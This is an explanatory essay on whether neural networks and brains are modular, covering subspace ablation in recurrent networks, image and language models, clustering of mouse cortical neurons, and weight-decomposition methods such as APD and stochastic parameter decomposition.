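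The motifs also helped the networks learn new tasks. Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on two tasks that together contained all the steps of a third, then froze everything except the weights from the third task's indicator input. The network learned the third task about as quickly and as well as one that had first learned all 14 other tasks. Networks learned it much more slowly if their first two tasks lacked one of the steps. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* includes the same 15 tasks as a test case because the shared structures make these networks easier to interpret.

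Driscoll and colleagues also measured how much each unit's activity varied in each period of each task. In networks restricted to positive activations, many of these variances were close to zero, because each unit took part in only some periods. The variances in tanh networks were not sparse. Yet the periods that resembled one another were the same in both kinds of network, so Driscoll and colleagues concluded that tanh networks have the same clusters, but that these clusters are not aligned with the units. They suggest that restricting activations to positive values, while also penalising activity, pushes the clusters onto separate units.

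That conclusion about tanh networks was based on similarities between variances. The reported silencing experiments all used a softplus network, so they could not show whether the hidden clusters in tanh networks could be disabled separately.

### Ablating the hidden modules

Saha and colleagues ran this missing test. The table gives the DDI for Anti and DM1 at each level. For the unit-level ablation, they removed the units with the most extreme FTV values.

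| Activation function | Units | Rotation | Linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

In the softplus network, silencing units already gives a clear double dissociation. Softplus never outputs zero, so every unit is always active, but separate units still serve separate functions. This makes the network a trained counterpart of the vehicle example.

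In the tanh network, silencing the units most specialised for one task harmed the other task at least as much. Searching for a better set of units raised the index only to 0.08. A rotation raised it to 0.37, so the two tasks depend on partly separate subspaces that don't correspond to any group of units.

The abstract's word for these dissociations, "sharp", fits the softplus network better than the tanh network. A response counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so a random direction would be right one time in five. An ablation that reduced a task to random responses would therefore lower accuracy by at least 0.75. The softplus network's drop of 0.73 is close to that, and the tanh network's drop of 0.47 is well below it.

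Small differences between the levels mean little. Every rotation is an invertible linear map, so the best linear map cannot be worse than the best rotation, yet the softplus network scored 0.73 with a rotation and 0.70 with a linear map. The search does not always find the best map, partly because it does not optimise the DDI directly. Each linear figure is also the highest obtained across several block sizes and limits on the condition number, which probably inflates it slightly. But with 500 test trials per task, an accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points, so chance cannot explain a DDI of 0.47.

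The method fails on two other pairs of tasks. One pair is DM1 and a version with a delay between the two stimuli, which requires the same comparison plus memory. The other is DM1 and a version in which the network must also ignore a second set of stimuli. Even with the most favourable settings for the linear map, the DDI for either pair was at most 0.05 in the softplus network and 0.002 in the tanh network.

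We would expect these failures given the shared motifs. If the delayed version uses all the machinery of DM1 and adds a memory, disabling the memory could harm the delayed version alone, but no ablation could harm DM1 alone. A double dissociation would therefore be impossible. So a low DDI for two tasks can mean that they share a module, not that the network has none. To find the modules, one would have to look for dissociations between steps such as memory and comparison, rather than between whole tasks.

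### When a rotation is not enough

Saha and colleagues also trained ten tanh networks on a task that neuroscientists have used with monkeys. Each network receives noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a context signal indicates which to report. Individual units respond to mixtures of motion, colour and context, as many cells in the cortex do.

For this task, neither units nor rotations gave a DDI much above zero at any block size. Linear maps with 15 dimensions per function gave an average DDI of about 0.28, and larger blocks increased it only slightly.

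| Ablated block | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

Ablating the motion block lowers performance on motion by 36.4 points, and ablating the colour block lowers performance on colour by 31.4 points. The larger of the two side effects is 3.6 points. The DDI is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or 0.278.

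The score of 0.28 greatly understates how clean this separation is. Each decision has only two possible answers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy, and the largest possible loss is about 37 points. The motion ablation reduces the network to guessing, and the colour ablation almost does. The DDI therefore cannot reach 1 on this task, and its values are not directly comparable between tasks with different chance levels.

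Ablating the residual also lowered performance on each decision by about 15 points, so the residual contains or supports something that both decisions use. With the block sizes that Saha and colleagues tested, the residual had at least 156 of the 256 dimensions. Removing most of the network's dimensions therefore harmed each decision less than removing that decision's own small block.

They compared their maps with a standard method that finds the single direction that best predicts each variable. The motion direction explained 77% of the variance in the strength of the motion evidence, and the colour direction explained 76% for colour. The two directions were almost exactly at right angles. Yet removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the network could do without a direction that predicted a variable well.

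### Could the map create the modules it finds?

An unrestricted linear map can separate any two subspaces that have no direction in common, and two randomly chosen 15-dimensional subspaces of a 256-dimensional space almost never share one. Finding such a map is therefore no evidence of modularity. To show modularity, one has to show that one subspace contains what the network needs for A and almost nothing it needs for B, which the map cannot guarantee.

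Two controls on the motion and colour networks support this reasoning by showing that the maps' flexibility alone does not produce the dissociation. For each learned map, Saha and colleagues tried 100 random maps that stretched the activations by exactly the same amounts but in random directions. The average DDI was 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the learned maps in this comparison. When they trained maps after shuffling the correct answers for motion and colour, the average DDI was 0.01.

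The random maps are an easy control to beat, because a random 15-dimensional subspace is unlikely to contain much of what the network needs for any purpose. The shuffled answers are a better test because they keep the training procedure, but a map trained on meaningless answers may also miss the important directions entirely. The strongest control is the failure on overlapping tasks, where the map had correct answers to learn from and directions that mattered but still could not produce a double dissociation.

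The same failure makes it unlikely that erasing task indicators explains the result for Anti and DM1. Each of the 11 tasks has its own indicator input. An ablation that removed the trace of that input from the network's activity might disable one task and spare another even if both used the same mechanism. But overlapping pairs also have separate indicators, and the method did not separate those pairs.

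Neither argument shows that the learned map is the only one that works. Rescaling or mixing the coordinates within a block doesn't change the effect of ablating that block, so the method identifies subspaces but not particular directions within them. Different training runs might also find somewhat different subspaces if the network stores the same information in several places.

### Images and sentences

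Pretrained image and language models have no list of separate tasks with correct answers, so Saha and colleagues trained *Q* on pairs of inputs instead. To separate content from style in images, they redrew 800 photographs in each of 800 artistic styles. They trained one block to give similar values to the same scene in different styles, and the other to give similar values to different scenes in the same style. Within each block, training also pushed the values for other images apart.

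They tested the blocks on 10,000 new images, made from 100 scenes and 100 styles. For each image, they found the 99 most similar images according to each block and counted how many shared its style and how many shared its content. The style ratio is the share of style matches in the style block divided by the share in the content block. The content ratio is the share of content matches in the content block divided by the share in the style block. A ratio of 1 means the blocks do not differ. The table gives the results for Swin Base, a transformer for images.

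| Map | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

The method found groupings of directions that separate content from style, but no groupings of units that do. The pattern was similar in most of the other image models. ResNets, an older family of convolutional networks, were the exception. Both ratios stayed below 1.3 in all five, even with an invertible map. Saha and colleagues suggest that ResNets encode style in a form that linear maps cannot easily separate. The method worked on two other convolutional families, VGG and ConvNeXt, so convolution itself is not the obstacle.

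The rise from 7.2 to 16.1 is harder to interpret than the rise in DDI. An invertible map can stretch the informative directions within a block and shrink the rest. This changes the nearest neighbours even if the block spans the same subspace, but it makes no difference to an ablation. The higher ratio may therefore partly reflect a better measure of similarity rather than subspaces that meet at an angle. Some of the maps for Swin Base had condition numbers of around 10,000, enough to separate two directions about a hundredth of a degree apart, but the separation also appeared with much smaller condition numbers.

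For language models, the two functions were syntax and meaning. The syntax pairs shared a grammatical structure but used different words, such as a sentence about whales breathing through blowholes and one about dolphins navigating through echoes. The meaning pairs were paraphrases. The tests measured whether each block ranked the right kind of partner as most similar. The syntax score is the fraction by which the meaning block falls short of the syntax block at finding a syntactic partner, and the meaning score is the fraction by which the syntax block falls short of the meaning block at finding a paraphrase. Each cell gives the syntax score and then the meaning score, counting a partner as found only if it ranked first.

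| Model | Permutation | Rotation | Invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 0.17 / 0.04 | 0.95 / 0.56 | 0.98 / 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | 0.33 / 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.94 / 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.85 / 0.48 | 0.95 / 0.79 |

Again, directions separate the functions much better than units do, although units partially separate them in Pythia 410M. Shared words may explain some of the directions' success. Saha and colleagues point out that paraphrases often have words in common. Sentences built on the same template can also share small words such as "through" and "when", and averaging the activations over a sentence preserves a trace of these. However, the researchers found that sentences with the same structure rarely had the same token in the same position.

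Controls on the image model gave the expected results. When Saha and colleagues shuffled the content and style labels during training, both ratios stayed close to 1. They also tried to separate the exact content of pictures of handwritten digits from the digit shown. The method failed, as it should, because the exact content determines the digit. In that experiment, the residual retained more information about style than either of the other two blocks, although nobody had trained the map to find style.

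Brain recordings also give some support for the division. The style block was the better predictor of activity in early visual areas, and the content block was the better predictor in higher areas involved in recognising objects. The division therefore follows a distinction that also matters in the brain, but the recordings do not show how the model uses the blocks.

The abstract says that content and style, and syntax and semantics, "dissociate under subspace ablation". But the main experiments on these models tested which images or sentences each block represents as similar, without ablating anything. They showed that content can be read separately from style, and syntax from meaning. A variable can be readable from a direction that the network hardly relies on, as the single directions for motion and colour show. Saha and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion that these results rest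 on retrieval, and propose removing the content subspace to check whether the model loses the ability to recognise objects but can still judge textures.

The case for hidden functional modules is thus good for small recurrent networks and incomplete for image and language models.

### What hidden modules are good for

If a function has its own units, another part of the network can use it through few connections, which Saha and colleagues note limits the wiring needed. An engineer who no longer needs the function can also delete those units to save computation. A function that has its own subspace but is spread across every unit has neither advantage, though anyone who knows the matrix that picks out the subspace can still monitor or disable the function.

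Orthogonal modules are easier to work with. If A's subspace is at right angles to everything else the network uses, a researcher can remove it without knowing what the rest is. With linear modularity, the researcher also has to know where B lies. In the 45-degree example, subtracting the second coordinate from the first gives a reading of A that is unaffected by B, but only because B's two coordinates are equal. Such a reading also becomes less reliable as the angle shrinks, and at 10 degrees it magnifies independent noise in the units almost sixfold.

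An ablation that spares B can still change other functions. Suppose the same two units also serve a function C with the vector (0, 1), at right angles to A. Simply removing A's direction would leave C unchanged. The ablation that spares B instead assigns C an A component of −1 and subtracts it, which changes C's vector to (1, 1). Saha and colleagues separated only two functions at a time and leave larger numbers to future work. Someone who wanted to disable one ability in a language model would have to protect many others and test each one.

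## What have the same tests shown in the brain?

Neuroscientists have long disagreed about whether neurons fall into classes with distinct functions or each respond to their own mixture of variables. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) compare the first, traditional view to a clock in which every neuron is a gear. They say this view does not fit many observations, especially in the higher areas of the cortex. Saha and colleagues tested artificial networks by deleting one direction from their activity. Experimenters can silence a brain area, but they cannot readily delete one direction from the activity of thousands of neurons, so most of the evidence about the brain comes from recorded activity.

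### What nonlinear mixing adds

Suppose an animal sees a light on the left or right (*x*) and hears a high or low tone (*y*), with each variable coded as 0 or 1. A neuron with linear mixed selectivity responds with a weighted sum of the two, such as 3*x* + 2*y*. In a neuron with nonlinear mixed selectivity, the effect of one variable depends on the other. For example, a neuron that fires only when both variables are 1 has the response *xy*.

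In an exclusive-or task, the animal must respond only when exactly one of the variables *x* and *y* is 1. A linear readout, such as a downstream neuron, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and responds if the sum passes a threshold. If all the input neurons mix *x* and *y* linearly, changing *x* from 0 to 1 changes the sum by the same amount whatever *y* is. The sums for (0, 0) and (1, 1) therefore add up to the same total as the sums for (0, 1) and (1, 0). But the task requires the first two sums to be below the threshold and the other two to be above it, which is impossible however many linear neurons there are.

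Adding one nonlinear neuron solves the problem:

| *x* | *y* | Nonlinear neuron, *xy* | Readout, *x* + *y* − 2*xy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without the nonlinear neuron, the four conditions lie in a plane. The nonlinear neuron moves one condition out of that plane, so a linear readout can separate the four in any way. With four yes-or-no variables there are 16 conditions. Linear mixing keeps them within four dimensions, but nonlinear mixing can spread them over 15, so a linear readout can again separate them in any way. Kaufman, Benna and colleagues (2022) describe this as the advantage of nonlinear mixing in *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries*.

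*The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, by Rigotti and colleagues (2013), bases its case on recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* describes work from Fusi's laboratory in which the dimensionality of monkeys' neural activity fell when they made mistakes in a memory task. This suggests, but does not prove, that the monkeys needed the extra dimensions to do the task correctly.

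Ostojic and Fusi (2023) point out in *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity* that when activity is high-dimensional because every condition produces its own random pattern, a readout can separate the conditions in many ways but generalises poorly. For instance, a readout that has learned to detect a left light during high tones might fail during low tones.

### Testing for classes of neurons

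Neurons with mixed responses can still fall into classes. Suppose half the neurons in a population respond to two variables, *x* and *y*, with about 3*x* + 2*y*, and the other half with about *x* − 4*y*. Every neuron responds to both variables, but there are two clear types. To look for such types, researchers plot each neuron as a point in selectivity space, where each axis gives the strength of the neuron's response to one variable. Classes appear as clusters of points, and neuroscientists call a population with such clusters categorical. If each neuron has its own mixture, the points form a single cloud.

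A test called PAIRS measures the angles between each neuron's vector and its nearest neighbours. Clusters make these angles smaller, because the vectors in a cluster point in similar directions. Stretching a cloud also makes the angles smaller, even if it has no clusters. For example, if the neurons' selectivities form a round two-dimensional Gaussian cloud, a third of them lie within 30 degrees of the first variable's axis. If selectivity to that variable is three times as spread out as selectivity to the other, two thirds do. A later version, ePAIRS (*e* for elliptical), therefore compares the data with a Gaussian cloud stretched in the same way.

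The two studies that introduced these tests reached opposite conclusions. Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) found no classes of neurons in the posterior parietal cortex of rats that combined sights and sounds to make a decision. Hirokawa and colleagues (2019) found classes in rats' orbitofrontal cortex, with groups of neurons that tracked variables such as confidence and reward. The difference between the tests probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The 2014 study used PAIRS, which compares the data with a round cloud. This makes clusters easier to find when the data form a stretched cloud, yet the study found none. The studies also differed in brain area and task. Khosla, Benna and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying and reconciling different perspectives on the structure of the neural code*, attribute seemingly contradictory findings in this field partly to inconsistent definitions.

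### Forty-three regions of the mouse cortex

A fairer comparison would apply one test to many brain areas during the same task. Posani, Wang and colleagues did this in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, a November 2024 preprint, analysing 13,733 neurons in 43 cortical regions from the International Brain Laboratory's public recordings. Mice turned a wheel to move a visual stimulus to the centre of a screen and received water if they turned it the right way. The stimulus appeared on one side 80% of the time for a block of trials, then the more likely side switched.

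For each neuron, they fitted a regression predicting its activity from eight variables: the block, the side and contrast of the stimulus, the mouse's choice, the outcome, and the movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue. This gave each neuron a position in an eight-dimensional selectivity space. They excluded neurons whose activity the regression barely helped predict, and tested only regions where at least 50 neurons remained.

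Posani and colleagues clustered the neurons in each region and measured the quality of the clusters with the silhouette score, which is high when neurons lie much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest neurons outside it. They ran the same procedure on an equal number of simulated neurons drawn from a single Gaussian with the data's mean and covariance, as in ePAIRS.

This comparison is needed because the algorithm finds clusters in any data. In a prefrontal region, it found one group of neurons that seemed to respond to whisking and another to a combination of stimulus side and choice, but the score was no higher than for the simulated neurons. Even in the primary visual cortex, which passed the test, some of the apparent clusters also appeared in the simulated data.

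The table gives the results at each scale. The pooled populations contain only regions that had no significant clusters of their own, grouped into modules by their anatomical connections and known functions.

| Population | More clustered than the simulated neurons? |
|---|---|
| Primary visual cortex | Yes |
| Primary auditory cortex | Yes |
| Upper-limb part of the primary somatosensory (touch) cortex | Yes |
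| Every other region tested | No |
| Somatomotor regions pooled | Yes, by about 7 standard deviations |
| Medial regions pooled | Yes, by about 5 standard deviations |
| Prefrontal regions pooled | No |
| Lateral regions pooled | No |
| All these regions pooled | Yes |

Pooling neurons from different regions can reveal clusters even if each region's neurons form a single cloud, because those clouds can lie in different parts of the selectivity space. The clusters then correspond to regions. *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, also reports that the researchers could often tell which module a neuron belonged to from its responses alone.

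Clustering also weakened from sensory to cognitive regions, with a rank correlation of −0.63 between a region's clustering and its position in the cortical hierarchy. The correlation was almost the same (−0.62) when Posani and colleagues described each neuron by its average activity in 16 conditions instead of by regression. This check is useful because the regression only adds up the effects of the variables, so it could not distinguish a neuron that responds to the exclusive-or of two variables from one that responds to neither.

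The evidence is weaker for some regions than for others. In the visual and auditory modules, only the primary areas had enough neurons to test, so secondary visual and auditory areas might also have clusters. Several other parts of the primary somatosensory cortex did not pass the test, so clusters are not a general property of primary sensory areas. A region can also fail because it has too few neurons for the test to detect weak clusters. Posani and colleagues take the clusters in the pooled populations as a sign that their method is sensitive, but those populations contain more neurons than any single region in them.

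### How many ways a readout can divide the conditions

Clusters limit dimensionality. If a region's neurons formed *k* groups of identical neurons, the region would work like *k* large neurons, and its activity could not spread over more than *k* dimensions. For less perfect clusters in random positions, Posani and colleagues derived the highest participation ratio that *M* conditions can have:

$$\mathrm{PR}_{\max} = \frac{M\,k\,(1+\sigma^2)^2}{1 + M + k\,(1+\sigma^2)^2}$$

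Here σ measures how much neurons in the same cluster differ. With 16 conditions and four clusters, the maximum participation ratio is about 3.0 if σ is 0 and 7.8 if σ is 1. In the recordings, regions with stronger clustering had lower participation ratios (a rank correlation of −0.75), and the formula predicted the observed values fairly well. Diverse neurons can therefore make activity higher-dimensional, but they don't always. For example, neurons that each mix four variables linearly, with random weights, form a single cloud without clusters, yet their activity has only four dimensions.

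Posani and colleagues also measured separability directly, using 16 conditions formed by combining four two-valued variables (stimulus side, stimulus contrast, block and whisking). A region that encodes only stimulus side cannot separate conditions that differ only in the other variables. For each region, they tried to distinguish every pair of conditions with a linear classifier, and merged conditions that the classifier could not separate. This left between 5 and 16 conditions per region, with more in regions higher in the hierarchy.

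They then randomly split each region's remaining conditions into two equal groups 200 times, each time training a linear classifier to tell the groups apart. The share of splits that a classifier can separate is called the shattering dimensionality. In the earlier example with two variables, there are three ways to split the four conditions into pairs. With linear mixing, a classifier can separate two of them, for a score of 0.67, and adding the nonlinear neuron raises the score to 1. In almost every region of the mouse cortex, the score was at least about 0.9.

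This near-maximal score is relative to what each region encodes. Sixteen conditions can be split equally in 6,435 ways and six conditions in only ten, so two regions with the same score can support very different numbers of splits. Merging also removes the pairs that would have been hardest to separate. A split counted as separable if the classifier was right at least 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

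High separability is also weak evidence that a region has learned anything. Posani and colleagues note that a network with random connections can easily have high-dimensional activity, much as a random transformer's activations can yield latents that are easy to describe. High separability does not rule out classes of neurons either, since the three clustered regions also scored highly.

Posani (2026) reported the same main findings from more than 14,000 units in an April 2026 talk, *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy*. The study appeared in *Nature* that July under almost the same title, according to SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible Than We Thought*. "Highly separable" fits the results better than the earlier title's "always high-dimensional", because separability was high almost everywhere but the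 participation ratio was lower in sensory regions.

### Separate subspaces without separate neurons

The lack of clusters within most regions is evidence against unit-level modularity there, at least for the variables in this task, but not against subspace modularity. Posani and colleagues say it is hard to predict whether the neurons in a rotated modular code would form clusters.

Two variables can occupy separate subspaces even when many neurons respond to both. Suppose eight neurons respond to variables A and B with strengths (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is 0 degrees for the first neuron, 45 for the second, 90 for the third and so on. These pairs of strengths are evenly spaced around a circle, so the neurons don't form clusters. Across the eight neurons, the direction for A is about (1, 0.7, 0, −0.7, −1, −0.7, 0, 0.7), and the direction for B is about (0, 0.7, 1, 0.7, 0, −0.7, −1, −0.7). The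 products of their matching entries add up to zero, so the two directions are at right angles. A readout along one of them is therefore unaffected by the other variable, although half of the neurons respond to both.

Real neural populations show the same combination. *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026) reviews evidence that sensory, memory, decision and movement signals can occupy nearly orthogonal directions in a population whose neurons form a continuum. In the motor cortex, for example, activity that prepares a movement can occupy a different subspace from activity during it. This would let an animal plan a movement without starting it too early.

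Random directions in a large population of neurons are nearly orthogonal, as they are in language models. An angle close to 90 degrees therefore shows that a readout can avoid interference, but not that learning or evolution separated the directions.

### How an experiment can create or hide clusters

Whether researchers find clusters of neurons depends on which variables they include. Two classes of neurons that differ only in their response to the size of a reward will look like one if every reward is the same size. When Posani and colleagues removed one variable at a time, they found that whisking and the block were among the variables that mattered most for the clusters in the primary visual cortex, so a purely visual analysis could have missed those clusters. Their eight variables explained only 16% of the variance in a typical neuron's activity. Much of the rest may be noise, but some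 may reflect variables they left out, such as paw movements and pupil size, which were missing from many sessions.

An omitted variable can also create clusters. Suppose alertness changes how strongly neurons respond, and mice were alert in some sessions and drowsy in others. Neurons from the two kinds of session could then form two clusters even if they would all respond alike in the same mouse on the same day. Posani and colleagues partly guarded against this by ignoring clusters in which most neurons came from a single session.

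The choice of neurons can have a similar effect. If selectivities are spread evenly between two variables and researchers keep only the neurons with an obvious preference, those neurons will form two clusters. Fusi told Columbia's Zuckerman Institute that the field spent decades discarding neurons whose responses nobody could understand. His coauthor Liam Paninski told The Transmitter that recording with a single electrode can miss quieter cells that respond to many stimuli. But selection can also remove specialists. Posani and colleagues excluded neurons that fired less than once every two seconds on average, and a neuron that responds only to something rare could easily fall below that limit.

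The mice had learned only one fairly simple task, often with far more training than they needed, and Posani and colleagues suggest that several complex tasks might reveal more clusters. Even then, the modules may be reused patterns of activity rather than groups of neurons. Technology Networks' *The Brain Uses “Cognitive Legos” To Rapidly Assemble Complex Behavior* describes a study in which two monkeys learned three related tasks. Two tasks required the same judgement about colour but different eye movements, and the third required a judgement about shape but the same eye movements as one of the colour tasks. Tafazoli, Buschman and colleagues found that the prefrontal cortex reused patterns of activity across tasks with shared components. These patterns resemble the motifs that Driscoll and colleagues found in recurrent networks.

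Coarse recordings hide differences between neighbouring neurons. If one class of neurons fires five more spikes per second when a stimulus is on the left, and an equal number of neurons intermixed with them fire five fewer, the average firing rate across both groups does not change. An electrode also picks up spikes from several cells, which researchers have to assign to individual neurons by the shape of each spike. If they mistake two specialised neurons for one, that apparent neuron will seem to have mixed selectivity.

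*Neural representations of visual memory in inferotemporal cortex reveal a generalizable framework* compares spikes with high-frequency field potentials, which roughly reflect the average spiking near an electrode. The two agreed well for variables that raise or lower a whole area's activity, such as whether a monkey has seen an image before, but poorly for variables that change only which neurons fire.

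Functional MRI averages over even more neurons, because each voxel (the small volume it measures) contains many thousands. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* reports that areas responding to faces, bodies or scenes contain clusters of voxels with different preferences. In an area that responds to bodies, for instance, separate clusters preferred different body parts. Each cluster is a patch of cortex whose neurons could still form either distinct classes or a continuum.

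## Does splitting the weights give a firmer test than splitting the activations?

Anyone with a copy of an artificial network has all of its weights, the fixed numbers by which each layer multiplies its inputs, whereas nobody can list the strength of every connection in a brain. Activations show what is present in a layer on a given input, while the weights determine what the network computes from it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, compare units to wires that only transmit information. Two functions can share a unit without sharing any of the weights that compute them.

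Part of a weight matrix may therefore be needed on few inputs even if every neuron it touches is always active. Suppose a layer has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and these weights:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

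The two terms on the right, components A and B respectively, are rank-one matrices. Each reads its input along one direction and writes to the neurons along another. If the layer's only inputs are (1, 1) and (1, −1), A reads 1 from the first and 0 from the second, and B does the reverse.

| Removed part | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Neuron 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
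| Top left weight | (1, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Component A | (0, 0) | (1, 3) |
| Component B | (3, 1) | (0, 0) |

Both neurons are active on both inputs, and removing either neuron or any single weight changes both outputs. However, each component is needed on only one input. Recording the layer's inputs would also reveal these two directions, but it would equally reveal a direction that has no effect on the layer because the weights map it to zero.

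### Masks over individual weights

The earlier tests looked for sets of individual weights. Csordás and colleagues trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained a mask on one task to keep or delete each weight. They penalised the mask for keeping weights, so it deleted most of the weights not needed for that task. The mask could not rescale weights, because that might have changed the function the network performed.

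In one experiment, networks learned to add and multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input indicated which to perform. The masks for the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers. When the researchers kept only the weights for one operation, a feedforward network tended to perform that operation even when the extra input indicated the other. A recurrent network tended to give invalid answers instead, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

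In another experiment, the networks performed two additions, *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate input and output units for each. A network that reused its weights would need only one set for adding. Deleting the weights for the first sum from a feedforward network left it 20% accurate on that sum and 94% accurate on the second. Deleting the weights for the second sum left it 21% accurate on that one and 92% accurate on the first. The separation was even clearer in recurrent networks.

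This is a double dissociation between two copies of the same function. Csordás and colleagues conclude that weight sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. Separate weights are therefore good evidence that a researcher can disable one job without disabling another, but poor evidence that the two jobs are different operations.

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) used a similar approach in *Break It Down* to look for subroutines, the simpler steps that make up a task. They pruned vision and language models down to the weights that one subroutine needed, then deleted those weights from the full model. This often disabled the subroutine while leaving another largely intact.

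A mask can miss structure, however, because it treats each weight as indivisible. In the example above, both inputs need all four weights, so a mask would show complete sharing. A mask trained on a whole task also doesn't show how much of the network any one input needs.

### Writing the weights as a sum

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) instead splits all of a network's weights into a sum of components, each of which can include part of every weight. The method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), requires that the components add up to the original weights, that as few as possible be needed on any one input, and that each be simple, meaning that it involves few directions and few layers.

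The example shows why the second requirement matters. The matrix *W* can also be split into its two columns, each a rank-one component that acts on one coordinate of the input. This split is just as faithful and simple, but the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) each need both columns. A and B are better because each input needs only one of them. If the layer received arbitrary mixtures of (1, 1) and (1, −1), nearly every input would need two components under either split, and there would be no reason to prefer A and B.

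To train the components, Braun and colleagues use gradients to estimate how much each one contributes to the output for a given input. They add up only the *k* highest-scoring components, run the network with those weights, and adjust the components to bring the output closer to the original. A further penalty favours simple components. In three kinds of toy network, the method recovered the known parts with small errors.

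APD is hard to use on larger networks. Each component is as big as the whole network, so a thousand components take a thousand times as much memory as the network. The researcher must also choose *k*, which fixes the average number of components in use, much as it does in a TopK SAE. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) report in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that APD recovered the right components only within a very narrow range of settings.

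Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, split gradients rather than the weights themselves. Their method, L3D, measures how far the model's output on one input is from its output on another, randomly chosen input. It then computes the gradient of this difference, which shows how a small change to each weight would affect it. Finally, L3D looks for directions in weight space such that a few of them can reconstruct each gradient.

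In a toy network that squares five numbers, L3D found one direction for each number. Moving the weights along one of these directions mainly changed the matching output. Chrisman and colleagues also split one attention block of a language model with 8 million parameters into 100 directions. A direction in use on 2% of inputs responded to "Thank", where the model predicts "you", while one in use on 41% had a much vaguer theme. On average, the directions were in use on 10% of inputs because the researchers had set that figure in advance. By the paper's measure of error, the directions also failed to rebuild 40% of the gradient, and a gradient only describes the effect of small changes. Removing a component would therefore give stronger evidence than L3D does about whether the network can do without it.

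### Removing unneeded components in every combination

The stochastic method of Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey replaces APD's fixed *k* with a test. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one components, as in the example, which take much less memory. A small trained network predicts how necessary each component is on the current input, as a number *g* between 0 and 1. The method then runs the model with altered weights:

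$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad m_c \text{ drawn evenly from } [g_c, 1]$$

Here *v* is the direction a component reads and *u* is the direction it writes to. A component with *g* = 1 stays at full strength, while one with *g* = 0 can take any strength from zero to full, independently of the others. The training loss penalises high values of *g* and changes in the model's output when the strengths vary.

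This is stricter than deleting all the unneeded components at once. If two components have effects that cancel, deleting both changes nothing, but deleting only one changes the output, so both count as needed. The test also handles the redundant neurons that single ablations miss. If either of two components is enough on its own, at least one must count as needed, because otherwise the test would sometimes remove both.

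The test also discourages the splitting that SAEs allow. Suppose a layer copies two-dimensional vectors unchanged, and the vectors point in every direction equally often. One could propose eight components, each copying the part of a vector along one of eight evenly spaced directions, and use only the nearest one on each input. This would give nearly the right output. But the eight together would copy every vector at four times its length, so a ninth component would have to subtract three copies to make the sum match the real weights. The test also requires the output to be right with all eight on and the ninth off, and that output would be four times too large. Splitting the layer into two components that are both needed on nearly every input would pass the test.

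Bushnaq and colleagues split the weights of a toy network that stores five sparse features in two dimensions, passes them through a matrix that copies its input, and then reads them out. The first matrix split into five components, each needed when one feature was present. The copying matrix split into two components, which together served every feature. The goal of training an SAE on the two-dimensional activations would be to find five sparse latents, and these would correctly describe the features, even though the copying matrix is used densely. Sparse features therefore don't imply that the weights acting on them are used sparsely.

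A larger toy network computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. Its input weights split into 100 components, one per function, but its output weights formed a single block of 50 components that were active together. APD had split the same output weights into about 100 parts, which Bushnaq and colleagues attribute to a poor choice of *k*. The 50 components had no preferred directions, so the method could identify the block but not meaningful parts inside it, which is also the problem with dense SAE latents.

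### Splitting a whole language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) extends the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Random changes to the weights seldom include the most harmful combination, so the paper's method, VPD, also searches for combinations that do as much damage as possible and requires the components to withstand them. VPD also adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than linearly with how often a component is needed.

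They split the model's 24 weight matrices, excluding those for the vocabulary, into 38,912 rank-one components. About 10,000 remained in use after training, and the average token needed 205, or 2.1% of those in use. By contrast, practically all of the model's neurons are active on every token if any nonzero value counts as active.

But some components are dense, despite the average of 205. One component in the last attention layer, for example, is needed on almost every token. It helps pass information from each token to the next, which the model does whatever the text is about.

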